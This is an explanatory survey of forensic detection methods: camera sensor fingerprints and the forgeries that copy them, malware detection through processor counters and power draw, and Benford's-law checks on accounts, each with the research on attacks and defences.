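The average leaves out a small area around the peak. A PCE of 60 means that the correlation at the peak is about 7.7 times (the square root of 60) its typical size elsewhere. Examiners commonly use 60 as the threshold. In a test on more than a million images from 6,896 cameras, this threshold gave a detection rate of 97.6% and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, according to *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025). At that rate, a false match is unlikely when an examiner checks one suspect's camera, but a search through a million fingerprints would produce about ten false matches.

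### Copying a fingerprint

Jan Lukáš, Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan published the method in 2006. In preliminary tests, Fridrich's laboratory matched 2,700 pictures to nine cameras without an error. In *Digital Cameras Have Unique Fingerprints*, Schneier (2006) asked whether someone could analyse 100 images from a camera and then doctor another picture to match, and guessed that it would be relatively easy. Fridrich told Binghamton University's research news that every forgery-detection technique, including this one, breaks at some point.

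Schneier's guess was largely right. Someone with enough of a person's public photographs can estimate the camera's fingerprint and add a faint copy of it to an unrelated picture. The picture then appears to come from that person's camera, so the forger can frame an innocent owner. Thomas Gloe, Matthias Kirchner and colleagues published an early investigation of this forgery, now called the **fingerprint-copy attack**, in 2007. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen presented a defense in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* in 2010 and published a journal article on both the attack and the defense in 2011.

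The idea of the attack was therefore public about three years before this countermeasure. All these dates refer to research papers, not to known forgeries.

### The triangle test

Goljan and colleagues call the camera's owner Alice and the forger Eve. Eve can't obtain a pure copy of the camera's fingerprint. She estimates it by averaging the residuals of stolen photographs, so her estimate also contains a little of the other noise in each one. When she adds the estimate to her picture, she adds that noise too. The forgery then correlates with each stolen photograph more strongly than two pictures from the same camera normally would with each other.

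This excess shrinks as Eve averages more photographs. Suppose the other noise in each residual has 20 times the variance of the sensor pattern. If Eve averages 20 photographs, each contributes a twentieth of its noise, and the correlation is about twice what a shared camera alone would produce. With 100 photographs it is 20% higher than expected, and with 200 it is 10% higher.

The **triangle test** measures this excess with three correlations. Alice first makes her own fingerprint from photographs that Eve cannot have had, for instance by taking new ones. She correlates it with the questioned picture and with one of her public photographs to measure how strongly each image carries the sensor pattern. From these two results, she predicts how strongly the images should correlate with each other. The prediction is roughly the product of the two results, adjusted for the content of the images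 and the quality of her fingerprint. She then measures that correlation directly. If it is much higher than predicted, Eve probably used the public photograph.

Goljan and colleagues forged six Flickr pictures to match another camera. They used 669 photographs not used in the forgeries to measure how much correlations normally differ from the prediction. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test identified every stolen photograph when Eve had used 20 of them. When she had used 100, it identified between 20% and 76%, depending on the forged picture. The worst result came from a picture with an overexposed sky, where there was no sensor pattern to measure.

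Alice can recover much of the lost power by testing photographs together. For one forgery made from 100 photographs, the test identified 48% of them individually. When Alice instead tested 40 photographs as a group, about half of them stolen, she detected the forgery 99% of the time. She can also detect a forgery without the stolen photographs if Eve plants the same fingerprint in two pictures, which Eve might do to make her accusation more convincing. Both pictures then contain the same leftover noise.

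In this case, forging one signal creates another, which Eve can't remove just by knowing about it. She can reduce it by stealing more photographs, if Alice has published enough of them. Her picture may also contain traces of JPEG compression settings that Alice's camera doesn't use, or of a different method of filling in colours between pixels. Processing the picture to remove these traces can add new ones.

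The test's main weakness is that Alice needs some of the stolen photographs. She may have to check every picture she has ever made public, and she cannot use any that she has since deleted.

### Attacks on the triangle test

The first attacks on the test followed within a few years. Roli, Cozzolino and colleagues (2014) proposed an algorithm to improve a forger's chances against it. Li, Luo and colleagues (2017), in *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, reduced the excess correlation by limiting how much of the leftover noise came from any single photograph.

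This worked better when Eve had more photographs. Li and colleagues used forgeries from a camera of the same model as Alice's and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 20 stolen photographs, the share of forgeries that the triangle test identified fell only from 99% to 97%. With 100, it fell from 92% to 54%, and with 300, from 67% to 7%. Nearly all the forgeries still passed as pictures from Alice's camera. But some settings of the attack produced a few correlations higher than those of the original attack, and Li and colleagues warned that these would be a strong sign of forgery.

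Pooling helps here too. Barni, Santoyo García and Tondi (2018) say in *An Improved Statistic for the Pooled Triangle Test against PRNU-Copy Attack* that it dramatically reduces the effect of the earlier attacks. The 2017 results support a weaker claim. With 300 stolen photographs, the new attack lowered detection by about 55 percentage points when Alice tested photographs individually and by 30 when she pooled 60 of them.

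Barni and colleagues also found a flaw in the pooled test. It summed the squared differences between measured and predicted correlations, so correlations that were too low counted as evidence of forgery just like those that were too high. Copying only makes them too high, so the improved version subtracts the square when the difference is negative.

This small change matters most when Eve has used many photographs and each leaves only a slight excess. If every correlation were a tenth of a standard deviation too high, the old total over 1,000 photographs would rise by only about 0.2 of its own standard deviation, but the new one would rise by about 2.9. In a test with small images and 1,000 public photographs, all used by the forger, the new version raised the detection rate from 8% to 95%. Barni and colleagues tried the new version only on the original attack, not on the 2017 one.

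A different defence relies on photographs the forger doesn't have. JPEG compression discards much of a picture's fine detail, including part of the sensor pattern. If Alice publishes only compressed photographs, Eve cannot estimate the missing part, but Alice can measure it from uncompressed ones she has kept private. *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (Quiring, Kirchner and Rieck, 2019) found that this missing part identifies a camera reliably at common compression levels, even under attack. The defence follows Kerckhoffs's principle, with Alice's uncompressed photographs as the key. It protects her only when the questioned picture is supposed to be an uncompressed original, so Eve can avoid it by presenting a JPEG.

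Forgers can also train a generative model to give a picture the traces of a chosen camera. *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Geradts, 2026) describes one such system, SpoC, published in 2021, which fooled programs that identify camera models. SpoC imitates the traces of a camera model, which would not be enough to frame the owner of one particular camera. Work published in 2025 extended the transfer of sensor fingerprints to AI-generated images.

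Such a network does not directly add up residuals from stolen photographs, so Geradts expects it to weaken the statistical link that the triangle test relies on, though how much of the link remains is uncertain. Geradts considers the main open problem to be building a detector for these forgeries that an examiner could explain in court.

### A trial with simulated cameras

Geradts, who works at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, released a free toolkit in November 2026 that lets examiners try the original attack and the triangle test on their own systems. To check it, Geradts ran 100 trials with simulated sensors. In each trial, the forger estimated camera A's fingerprint from 10 of its pictures and copied it into a picture from camera B, just strongly enough to reach a PCE of 60. The average PCE before copying was about zero. The copying typically changed the brightness by only about 0.3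 of a level on the 0-to-255 scale, far too little to see.

Geradts used a simpler triangle test than the original. For every pair of the forger's source pictures, it multiplies three correlations: the questioned picture with each of the two, and the two with each other. The score is the distance between the largest product and the median for 20 pictures from unrelated cameras, divided by an estimate of their standard deviation.

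The test separated forged from innocent pictures with an AUC of 0.999. At a threshold of 6.9, it caught every forgery and wrongly flagged 5% of innocent pictures. In the trials, 13% of innocent pictures scored above 3, compared with about 0.1% expected under a normal distribution, and one scored 16.1. Geradts therefore warns against fixed thresholds and recommends using a comparison group to set the threshold, since a false finding of forgery can do as much damage as a missed one.

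These results are weak evidence of performance in real cases. Simulation makes it certain which camera took each picture, but the simulated images were only 128 pixels square and lacked the compression and colour processing of real photographs. Geradts attributes some of the high innocent scores to the artificial scenes and says that examiners must derive new thresholds from real devices. The forger also used only 10 photographs, and the examiner had all of them, which is close to the easiest case for a triangle test.

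The choice of innocent pictures is a more serious problem. They all came from camera B, so their PCE was presumably near zero and no examiner would have attributed them to camera A. In a real dispute, the test has to distinguish a forgery from a genuine camera A photograph, which shares a fingerprint with the source pictures. Geradts's version does not subtract the correlation that a shared camera would explain, so genuine photographs might also score high. Barni and colleagues avoided this problem by using 300 genuine photographs from the victim's camera as their innocent cases.

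### False matches on recent phones

The simulated sensors also had nothing in common, whereas phones of the same model share the software that processes their pictures. In 2021, Massimo Iuliani, Marco Fontani and Alessandro Piva reported that photographs from some recent devices matched the fingerprints of other devices. Later studies traced several of these matches to patterns that the phones' software adds.

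One such pattern comes from the iPhone's portrait mode, which blurs the background to imitate an expensive lens. Blurring removes natural noise, so the software adds artificial noise to make the result look realistic. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez, 2025) found that this noise follows a fixed base pattern for a given iPhone model and iOS version. Two portraits from different phones can therefore match because they share the artificial noise, and the blurred areas retain little of the real fingerprint. Leaving those areas out of the comparison greatly reduced false matches.

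Several Samsung phones have a similar problem in ordinary photographs. When Vázquez-Padín and colleagues took a fingerprint from one Galaxy S10, most pictures from other phones in the international S9 and S10 ranges scored above 60 against it. They traced this to a repeating diagonal pattern of unclear origin. In the cheaper A53 to A56 models, most comparisons scored above 10,000 whether or not the picture came from the fingerprinted phone. A fingerprint made from the S10's raw images, which bypass the processing, produced no false matches at the usual threshold and still identified 94% of that phone's pictures. But the examiner needs the phone itself to make this fingerprint, and the cheaper models can't take raw images.

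In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) tested 30 recent phones in October. They used 1,200 ordinary photographs without digital zoom and compared each phone only with others of the same model and software version. They set each group's threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate. They then tried a corrected score, which subtracts the photograph's average PCE against the other phones in the group, removing much of what the phones have in common.

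| Phone | PCE threshold for 5% false positives | Detection rate, ordinary PCE | Detection rate, corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max | 213 to 1,527 | 11.2% to 32.5% | 77.5% to 93.8% |
| Galaxy S25 Ultra | 719 to 1,802 | 30.0% to 51.7% | 44.0% to 70.0% |
| Pixel 10 Pro and Pro XL | 2,051 to 2,652 | 50.8% to 52.5% | 60.0% to 77.5% |

The ranges cover different software versions and, for the Pixel, two models. Every threshold is far above 60, so at the usual setting more than 5% of comparisons with the wrong phone would count as matches. Someone who wanted to frame the owner of such a phone might be able to use an unaltered picture from another phone of the same model instead of copying a fingerprint. The triangle test would then have no copied noise to detect.

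The corrected scores show that the individual fingerprint survives the processing, most clearly on the iPhone. They are still far from the 97.6% detection at one false match in 100,000 that made the method attractive, although that older test included different camera models. The groups also had only two to six phones each, and a 5% false-positive rate is much too high for a criminal case.

Loison and colleagues say that the corrected score is not yet suitable for casework. It relies on the assumption that the phone that took the picture is among the candidates, and its value changes when the list of candidates changes. In their tests, the right phone was always among the candidates, which lowered the scores of the wrong phones and made them easier to reject. An investigator with a single seized phone cannot assume that it took the picture. A fixed reference set of phones known to be innocent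 might solve this, but they leave that question open.

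## Processor counters and power draw in malware detection

Malware writers can rewrite a program's code, but the program still has to run on a processor. **Hardware performance counters** are registers in the processor that count events as it runs, and engineers use them to find out why software is slow. Since 2013, researchers have also used them to look for malware. Their detectors perform well in some laboratory tests, but critics doubt that the detectors measure anything specific to malware, and researchers acting as attackers have repeatedly evaded them. A related method measures a device's power draw from outside.

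### What the counters record

Processors can count more than 100 kinds of event, including loads (reads from memory), stores (writes to memory), cache misses and branch mispredictions. A cache miss occurs when data is not in the small, fast memory next to the processor, which must then fetch it from somewhere slower. A branch misprediction occurs when the processor wrongly guesses which way a program will go at an "if". Each count depends on what the program does and on how the processor handles it, so a programmer can't set it directly.

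Antivirus software has traditionally compared files with known malicious code. Malware writers responded by encrypting the code and then by producing many variants of the same program. Demme, Maycock and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection with Performance Counters* (2013), collected 187 variants of one Android program, AnserverBot. They reasoned that every variant still has to do the program's job. A program that secretly records a phone's location, for example, has to start the GPS receiver, wait for a signal, decode it, store the result and eventually send it out. If each phase leaves a typical pattern in the processor's performance counters, a detector trained on a few variants should recognise the rest.

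### From samples to a verdict

Demme and colleagues' detector interrupts the processor and reads its counters every 25,000 cycles on a phone chip, or every 50,000 on an Intel chip. The phone chip can count six kinds of event at once, and the Intel chip can count four. At a billion cycles a second, the phone chip would produce 40,000 readings a second, each containing six counts.

A single reading is very noisy, so in some versions the detector groups 32 or 128 readings and records how often each count fell within each range. A classifier then estimates the probability that the numbers came from malware. One of the classifiers was a decision tree, which applies a series of tests, such as whether the number of cache misses exceeds some value, and learns those tests from labelled examples. Judging shorter stretches separately had produced too many false positives, so the detector combines the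 probabilities for a whole application, or for one thread (a strand of work within an application), and flags it if the result passes a threshold.

Demme and colleagues used 503 malicious and 210 innocent programs, and reported nearly 90% accuracy at 3% false positives for some mobile malware. With a false-positive rate of up to 10%, the detector flagged between 25% and 100% of the malicious threads in each of 37 families of Android malware. One family, AnserverBot, supplied 83% of the malicious threads. The detector flagged 96.6% of AnserverBot's threads but only 77% of the rest.

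The innocent threads were also unevenly distributed, with most coming from one Android system process that the classifiers recognised very well. The results were worse without it. When the detector scored whole applications, the music app Pandora got 0.53, the same as the malware AnserverBot. However, Demme and colleagues labelled every thread of a malicious application as malware, although many such applications contain ordinary code, so some of the apparent misses may have been correct.

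Rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, were harder to detect. They intercept the work of other programs instead of running as separate programs, so they change the counts only slightly.

### Looking for departures from normal

A detector trained on known malware may miss a new kind. *Unsupervised Anomaly-based Malware Detection using Hardware Features* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2014) instead models the normal behaviour of two often-attacked programs, Internet Explorer 8 and Adobe's PDF reader, and looks for departures from it. An attack makes the program run foreign code, which should disturb its usual processor counter readings.

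The detector read four counters after every window of 512,000 instructions. Attacks changed the raw counts too little to see, so the detector rescaled the counts to magnify small differences and judged four consecutive windows together. For Internet Explorer, it identified every window during an attack, with a false-positive rate of 1.1% and a slowdown of 1.5%.

At a billion instructions a second, that 1.1% false-positive rate would mean at least five false alarms every second. Since an attack typically lasted nearly 20 windows, a detector could wait for several suspicious windows in a row, but harmless disturbances may also affect consecutive windows. Detection also varied by stage of the attack. The AUC was 0.995 for the short code that downloads the main malware, but 0.678 for the even shorter code that runs before it, which averaged 2,182 instructions, less than 0.5% of a 512,000-instruction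 window.

Tang and colleagues also considered an attacker with full knowledge of the detector's four events. They padded the attack code with harmless instructions to make its counts look normal, and detection performance fell by at most 6.5%. The padding was awkward because changing one count usually changed others, and too much of it made the code more conspicuous. But they adjusted only one kind of event at a time, and they expected that adjusting several together would weaken detection more. They did not build the attack they considered most powerful, which would borrow the target program's own behaviour.

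One proposed defence is to keep the monitored events secret. Chip makers could use events that they don't document, as they already do to manage a processor's power. This would make evasion harder, but it conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle, and one leak could expose the events in every chip of the same model.

Tang and colleagues also proposed random selection, as in image forensics. A defender who chooses four events from a pool of ten and varies how many windows are judged together can build 840 different models, or 19,380 with a pool of 20. The larger number is equivalent to a key of only about 14 bits, far too short to protect a cipher, but malware that has to work on many machines would need to get past most of the models.

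### The power draw of a medical device

Some computers can't run a detector. Manufacturers of medical devices, for example, often forbid hospitals to install antivirus software or even security updates, because they certified the device only as shipped. In *WattsUpDoc*, Clark, Ransford and colleagues (2013) instead measured power draw at the wall outlet, which required no changes to the device. Clark, Ransford and Fu had pointed out in earlier work that power draw reveals more than it used to, because newer computers use less power when idle and so their activity stands out. The same principle may help to reveal AI training from outside a data centre.

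Researchers tested WattsUpDoc on a machine that mixes liquids for intravenous feeding and on a computer that controls electrical substations. Both ran a version of Windows XP but did only a few repetitive jobs, which made their normal power draw easy to describe. A small resistor in the outlet let the team sample the current 250,000 times a second. WattsUpDoc cut the recording into five-second pieces and described each with 18 numbers. Eight, such as the mean and the variance, summarised the strength of the signal, and ten gave its energy in different frequency bands. A classifier then labelled each piece normal or abnormal.

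The detector identified malware it had trained on with an accuracy of at least 94% on the mixing machine and 98% on the substation computer. Its accuracy on new malware was 91.3% on one device and 84.2% on the other. Clark and colleagues compared these figures with detection rates of 55% for a commercial antivirus product and 86% for another research detector. The comparison is loose because accuracy also counts normal activity that a detector labels correctly, while a detection rate counts only malware.

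WattsUpDoc depends on the adversary's ignorance, and Clark and colleagues acknowledged this by excluding well-funded attackers who know about the monitor and design malware to evade it. The exclusion was reasonable for hospitals at the time. Two security professionals at academic medical centres told the team that they had seen no targeted attacks on medical devices, and one listed ordinary, widespread malware among the main threats. Such malware infects a medical device because the device runs Windows, and its writers have no reason to consider the device's power draw.

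Secure Medicine (2013), a blog on medical device security, reported that the tests took place in a controlled laboratory and that the team was looking for hospitals and manufacturers to try the prototype. Some of the prototype's developers then founded Virta Labs. WeLiveSecurity (2015) reported in April that two large US hospitals would be the first to try the monitor, and MPO's *Medical Device Security Is Target of Malware Detection Tool* (2015) described it as a finished product in August. Neither article gave a detection rate from a working hospital.

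### Do the counts distinguish malware?

Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018) argue in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?* that low-level counts can't reliably separate malicious programs from innocent ones. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. A careful user may run the same encryption on the same files to keep them private. The processor does the same work in both cases, but the first is a crime because the attacker holds the key. In their view, earlier researchers had found a correlation in their samples and treated it as a cause.

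They examined eight earlier papers and found at least two of five faults in each. Some researchers had recorded instructions with slow analysis software instead of reading the counters. Others had run programs inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), where the counts differ from those on a real computer. Some had put runs of the same program in both the training and the test data. Many had done little or no cross-validation (repeating the test with different divisions of the data), and many had used fewer than 1,000 programs.

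The criticism that the same programs appear in both training and testing applies only partly to Demme and colleagues. They used different benign applications for each. When a malware family had several variants, they trained on a third of them and tested on the rest. But about half of the families had only one variant, so they used it for both training and testing.

Zhou and colleagues ran 962 malicious and 962 benign programs on real Windows 7 machines, 32 times each, for a minute at a time, and recorded six kinds of processor event. They split the data into training and test sets in two ways, either mixing all the runs or keeping every run of a program in the same set. Their main measure was the F1 score, which is high only when both the detection rate and precision (the share of alarms that are correct) are high.

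| Classifier | F1, runs mixed | F1, programs kept apart | Average of 1,000 repeats, runs mixed | Average of 1,000 repeats, programs kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| Decision tree | 83.4% | 80.2% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.6% | 80.2% | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Neural network | 78.8% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| AdaBoost | 75.0% | 70.3% | 72.3% | 73.4% |
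| Naive Bayes | 14.3% | 9.9% | 12.2% | 12.2% |

Zhou and colleagues concluded from a single division of the data that mixing runs exaggerates performance, but the averages hardly differ between the two methods. The neural network's drop to 35.7% was evidently an outlier. The averages may be so close because the 962 malicious programs came from only 35 families, so most "new" malware probably had close relatives in the training data. Putting each family entirely in either the training or the test data would have been a harder test.

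Zhou and colleagues' experiment may even have overstated the detectors' performance. The benign programs had internet access, and those that opened a window received simulated keystrokes and mouse clicks, while the malware had neither. They say the difference in network access did not affect the results because both kinds of program worked properly. But a classifier might have learned to recognise some of these conditions, much as the pulse detectors learned to recognise which collection a video came from.

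Their best-known figure is that such a detector would flag 264 of the 1,323 program files in a standard Windows 7 installation. They calculated this by treating a 20% false discovery rate (the share of alarms that are false) as a false-positive rate (the share of harmless programs flagged). Their own random forest had a false-positive rate of about 14.5% when no program appeared in both the training and test data, which would mean about 190 flagged files. That is still too many for the detector to be used on its own, so their practical conclusion holds despite the mistake.

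The team also hid simple ransomware inside the text editor Notepad++ and had it encrypt one file every five seconds. Five of the six classifiers failed to detect it, and the sixth did about as well as guessing, because the editor's ordinary activity masked the small change the ransomware made in the counts. The test covered only one program, but the ransomware did not rely on any knowledge of the detectors.

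F1 scores above 80% are still far better than guessing, so the counts carry information about what present-day malware tends to do. That may not last, because malware can do harm through operations that innocent programs also perform, as the ransomware example shows. In *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters and Machine Learning* (2021), the same team restated the criticism with the same data. They acknowledged that many researchers had since improved their methods and that the counters may help detect attacks on the hardware itself.

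### Copying a detector and evading it

The Notepad++ program escaped detection without trying to imitate anything. Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues, in *RHMD* (2017), studied an attacker who deliberately adapts to the detector. This attacker has a machine with a similar detector, runs many programs on it, and uses the detector's verdicts to train a copy. The attacker can also work out which kind of count and what window length the detector uses, because a copy agrees best with the original when both are the same. Copies of a simple linear detector disagreed with it on less than 1% of cases.

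The researchers then used the copy to decide which harmless instructions to add to real malware. Most of the modified malware got past the linear detector while running about 10% slower. With a slightly larger change, it got past a neural network about 80% of the time. Adding randomly chosen instructions did not have this effect. The attack therefore depended on what the attacker had learned from the detector's verdicts, and hiding the detector's design gave little protection while attackers could still see those verdicts.

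Retraining on the altered malware did not help the linear detector, which could catch the new versions only by missing more of the old ones. A neural network did better, catching the previous round's malware each time Khasawneh and colleagues retrained it, but they could copy the new detector and evade it again. After seven rounds, retraining no longer worked because the network couldn't separate malware from normal programs. The malware also ran more slowly in each round, so a real attacker might have given up before then.

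An attacker with unlimited patience can spread the malicious work so thinly through a normal program that no detector of this kind will find it. Khasawneh and colleagues excluded that case by assuming that the attacker wants the malware to run quickly, as it must to send spam, generate fake clicks on advertisements or spy on other programs through timing. Imitating a normal program costs these attackers money because it slows the malware, but it costs much less for someone who can wait a month to copy a few files.

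Retraining looked more successful in *HMD-Hardener*, a 2021 study by Dhavlle, Shukla and colleagues. They ran a second program around the target application to produce misleading counts, and detection accuracy fell from 82% to 18.1%. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the attack had pushed the detector toward wrong answers as well as hiding the signal. Training on such attacks brought accuracy back to 81.2%. In Khasawneh and colleagues' experiment, such recoveries lasted only until the attacker copied the new detector.

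### Switching detectors at random

Khasawneh and colleagues mainly proposed keeping several detectors and switching between them unpredictably. Their argument comes from learnability theory, which studies how many examples a learner needs to reproduce a rule. A single detector always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker who knows what type of rule it uses and what it measures can copy it as accurately as they want by making enough queries. A more complicated rule only increases the number of queries needed.

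Switching randomly between detectors makes them harder to copy because the same input can get different answers. Suppose a defender uses two detectors equally often and they disagree on 30% of programs. A copy that gives one answer for each program will be wrong half the time on those 30%, so its error can't fall below 15%, however many queries the attacker makes. With six detectors, built from three kinds of measurement and two window lengths, Khasawneh and colleagues measured an error of about 25% in the attacker's copy. Malware altered using these copies could no longer evade detection. A three-detector version added 1.72% to the area of a test processor and 0.78% to its power use.

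The weakness of this defense is that its detectors have to disagree, and when two disagree about a program, one of them is wrong. According to the theory, an attacker can make a copy of the detectors whose error rate is at most twice that of the worst one, so if every detector were 99% accurate, the copy would be wrong at most 2% of the time. Khasawneh and colleagues therefore recommend a varied set of simple, rather inaccurate detectors, and they average the verdicts over many windows to recover some of the lost accuracy.

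Switching randomly between detectors still fails against malware that every detector classifies as normal. Khasawneh and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knows all the detectors can evade them one by one, though each evasion slows the malware. They suggest drawing the active set of detectors at random from a much larger pool, which resembles proposals for keyed monitoring of a language model's activations.

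In *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks*, Kuruvila, Kundu and Basu (2020) tested a similar defence that also varies which counters each classifier reads. In their replication of an attack, a decision tree's precision fell from 75.7% to 54.0%. Random switching improved accuracy on the altered data by up to 31.5%, bringing it nearly back to its original level, which was only about 76%. They put the chance of guessing the exact combination of counters and classifiers at about 10^−1864 for a processor with 20 counters, but this is weak evidence of security because an attacker can evade the detectors without identifying them.

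### Recent studies

Accuracy has not improved much since 2013. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2024) compared 18 types of classifier on 3,700 malicious and 3,700 benign samples. A neural network reached 82.3% accuracy with 16 counters, 79.0% with four and 76.6% with two. Only the smaller sets are practical for continuous monitoring, because a processor can't read 16 counters at once.

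In October 2026, some of the same researchers studied a different threat, faults in the detector's own circuits caused by ageing or by an attacker disturbing the chip (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues, *Silent Blindness*, 2026). They simulated more than 450,000 faults. In a decision tree that used four counters, the worst single fault reduced the detection rate from 97.0% to 36.9%. The 97.0% overstates the tree's detection rate on new malware because it includes programs from the training data, but the drop still shows that one fault can greatly reduce detection.

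Only 3.9% of the possible faults in that tree lowered the detection rate by five percentage points or more. A linear detector had 25 places where a fault could occur, but 28% of its faults were that serious, and one reduced detection to zero. About half of the tree's faults did not noticeably change the detection rate or the false-positive rate, so an operator watching the alarms would not find them. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues calculated that protecting 16 of the tree's 115 parts would limit the worst loss to 3.3 percentage points. This calculation assumes the protection works perfectly, and they have not tested the protection on a physical chip.

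### Use outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out all the evasions described here. Tang and colleagues tested imitation a year after Demme and colleagues' paper, and Khasawneh and colleagues' more successful attack came three years after that. Most of the laboratory attackers could query a similar detector as often as they liked, while a criminal might have to work without seeing the detector's results.

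Little is public about the detectors in commercial processors. Khasawneh and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips appeared to use one, but that the technical details were unpublished. Intel offers Threat Detection Technology, which applies machine learning to data from the processor's counters, and Microsoft announced in 2021 that its Defender software would use it to find hidden cryptocurrency mining. Mining suits this kind of detector because it consists of heavy, repetitive computation, and a miner that slows down to avoid detection earns less.

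## Digit patterns in fabricated accounts

Someone who invents an invoice thinks about how large it should be, but rarely about how often each digit appears in the books. In many sets of genuine figures, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Statisticians call this pattern **Benford's law**, and auditors and tax officials look for accounts that depart from it. The evidence that this check catches fraud is mixed, partly because people who invent numbers often come close to the expected first-digit frequencies without trying. A fraudster who knows the law can match the expected frequency of every digit with a spreadsheet formula. It is much harder to make the same figures agree with prices, dates and other people's records.

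### Where the pattern comes from

In 1881, the astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed that the early pages of books of logarithms, for numbers beginning with 1, were more worn than the later ones, as *Benford's Curse* (2025) recounts. Frank Benford rediscovered the pattern in the 1930s and checked it on many kinds of data, including populations and figures from newspaper articles. The share of numbers with first digit d is

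P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Steady growth can cause this. Savings that grow by 7% a year take about ten years to go from 1,000 to 2,000, but only about a year and a half to go from 9,000 to 10,000. The balance therefore begins with 1 for about 30% of the time it takes to grow tenfold. The mathematician Theodore Hill proved that numbers mixed from many different distributions also tend to follow the law, so a set of accounts with wages, rents and sales may follow it even if none of these does separately.

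Coppier, Michetti and Scaccia (2026), in *Potentiality of Benford's law in deriving a firm-level evasion indicator for Italy*, list three features that make data more likely to fit Benford's law well: plenty of numbers, values that span several orders of magnitude, and no artificial limits. Invoice numbers don't fit because they run in sequence. Expense claims capped at 50 euros don't fit because staff may submit many claims just under the cap. Even data without such obvious problems may not fit closely. One survey of 230 data sets found that fewer than 13% followed the law precisely. Cerioli, Barabesi and colleagues (2018), in *Newcomb–Benford law and the detection of frauds in international trade*, warn that no general theory can predict exactly whether honest data will fit.

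Benford's law also covers later digits, but their frequencies soon become nearly equal. The second digit is 0 in 12.0% of cases and 9 in 8.5%. For the fourth digit, the shares are 10.02% and 9.98%.

Multiplying every number by the same amount, for example to convert dollars to euros, leaves the pattern unchanged. A first-digit test therefore misses a shop that reports every sale at 80% of its value. It also misses a shop that leaves out a random third of its sales, because the first digits of the remaining sales still follow the law.

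### Testing a ledger

Suppose an honest wholesaler's ledger has 1,000 payments. Sixteen are fixed delivery charges of 50 euros, and the rest follow Benford's law almost exactly. The usual test is the chi-squared statistic. For each digit, the auditor squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds up the results.

| First digit | Expected | Observed | Contribution |
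|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301.0 | 297 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 176.1 | 173 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 124.9 | 123 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 96.9 | 95 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 79.2 | 94 | 2.77 |
| 6 | 66.9 | 66 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 58.0 | 57 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 51.2 | 50 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 45.8 | 45 | 0.01 |

The total is 3.02. If payments followed the law and were independent of each other, the total would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time, so this ledger passes easily. If the business grows and the ledger has 10,000 payments in the same proportions, every contribution is ten times as large and the total is 30.2. A total that high would occur by chance in only about one in 5,000 ledgers, so the wholesaler now fails the test because of a delivery charge.

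Real accounts follow Benford's law only approximately, so a large enough ledger will nearly always fail the test. Auditors can instead use the average difference between the observed and expected shares, which is 0.33 percentage points for both ledgers. But someone has to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

In a small ledger, the test has the opposite problem and can miss fraud. Sixteen fake invoices for 5,000 euros each would produce the same counts as the delivery charges and would also pass. *Testing the Newcomb-Benford Law* (Hassler and Hosseinkouchack, 2019) found that two widely used tests are poor at detecting particular patterns of fraud, and recommended a simple test of whether the average digit has shifted in one direction. Any digit test still needs many entries, so these tests suit a yearly audit better than scoring live payments.

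### What people do when they invent numbers

When a researcher asked people to guess real quantities, such as the US national debt, the first digits of their guesses came closer to Benford's law than to equal frequencies. Earlier experiments had seemed to show that people could not imitate the law, because participants made up random numbers of four or six digits whose first digits did not fit it. But *Generalized Benford's Law as a Lie Detector* (Gauvrit, Houillon and Delahaye, 2017) points out that four-digit whole numbers all lie between 1,000 and 9,999, where there is little reason to expect the law to hold.

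In *Not the First Digit! Using Benford's Law to Detect Fraudulent Scientific Data* (2004; journal version: 2007), Diekmann gave people a more realistic task. Students in statistics courses at the University of Berne invented regression coefficients, which estimate how much one quantity changes with another. The coefficients had to support the claim that higher unemployment benefits lead to longer unemployment, and they had to look like the results of a real analysis. Each student wrote ten four-digit coefficients in the first two experiments and up to 100 in the third.

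In the first two experiments, with 10 and 13 usable questionnaires, the first digits passed the chi-squared test and the second digits failed it. The third experiment produced enough numbers to test each person separately. Of 14 students, three failed on the first digit, ten on the second, 12 on the third and 13 on the fourth. Chance alone would produce about one failure per digit. The students probably did better on the first digit because it largely determines how big an effect looks, so they had to think about it, whereas they gave the later digits little thought.

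The experiments were small, and five of the 14 people wrote fewer than 50 numbers, too few for the usual significance levels to be accurate. The pattern is still clear in the pooled numbers, where the first digits passed and all the later digits failed decisively.

Diekmann also checked whether genuine coefficients from articles in the American Journal of Sociology follow Benford's law. The first digits fitted well in one sample but failed the test in a second, of 1,457 coefficients, mainly because 10.1% began with 5 instead of the expected 7.9%. Diekmann reported a good fit for the second digits, but the draft evidently misprints the test result, repeating the one for the first digits of the earlier sample. Diekmann did not check third and fourth digits, so there is no false-positive rate for the digits that exposed the most students.

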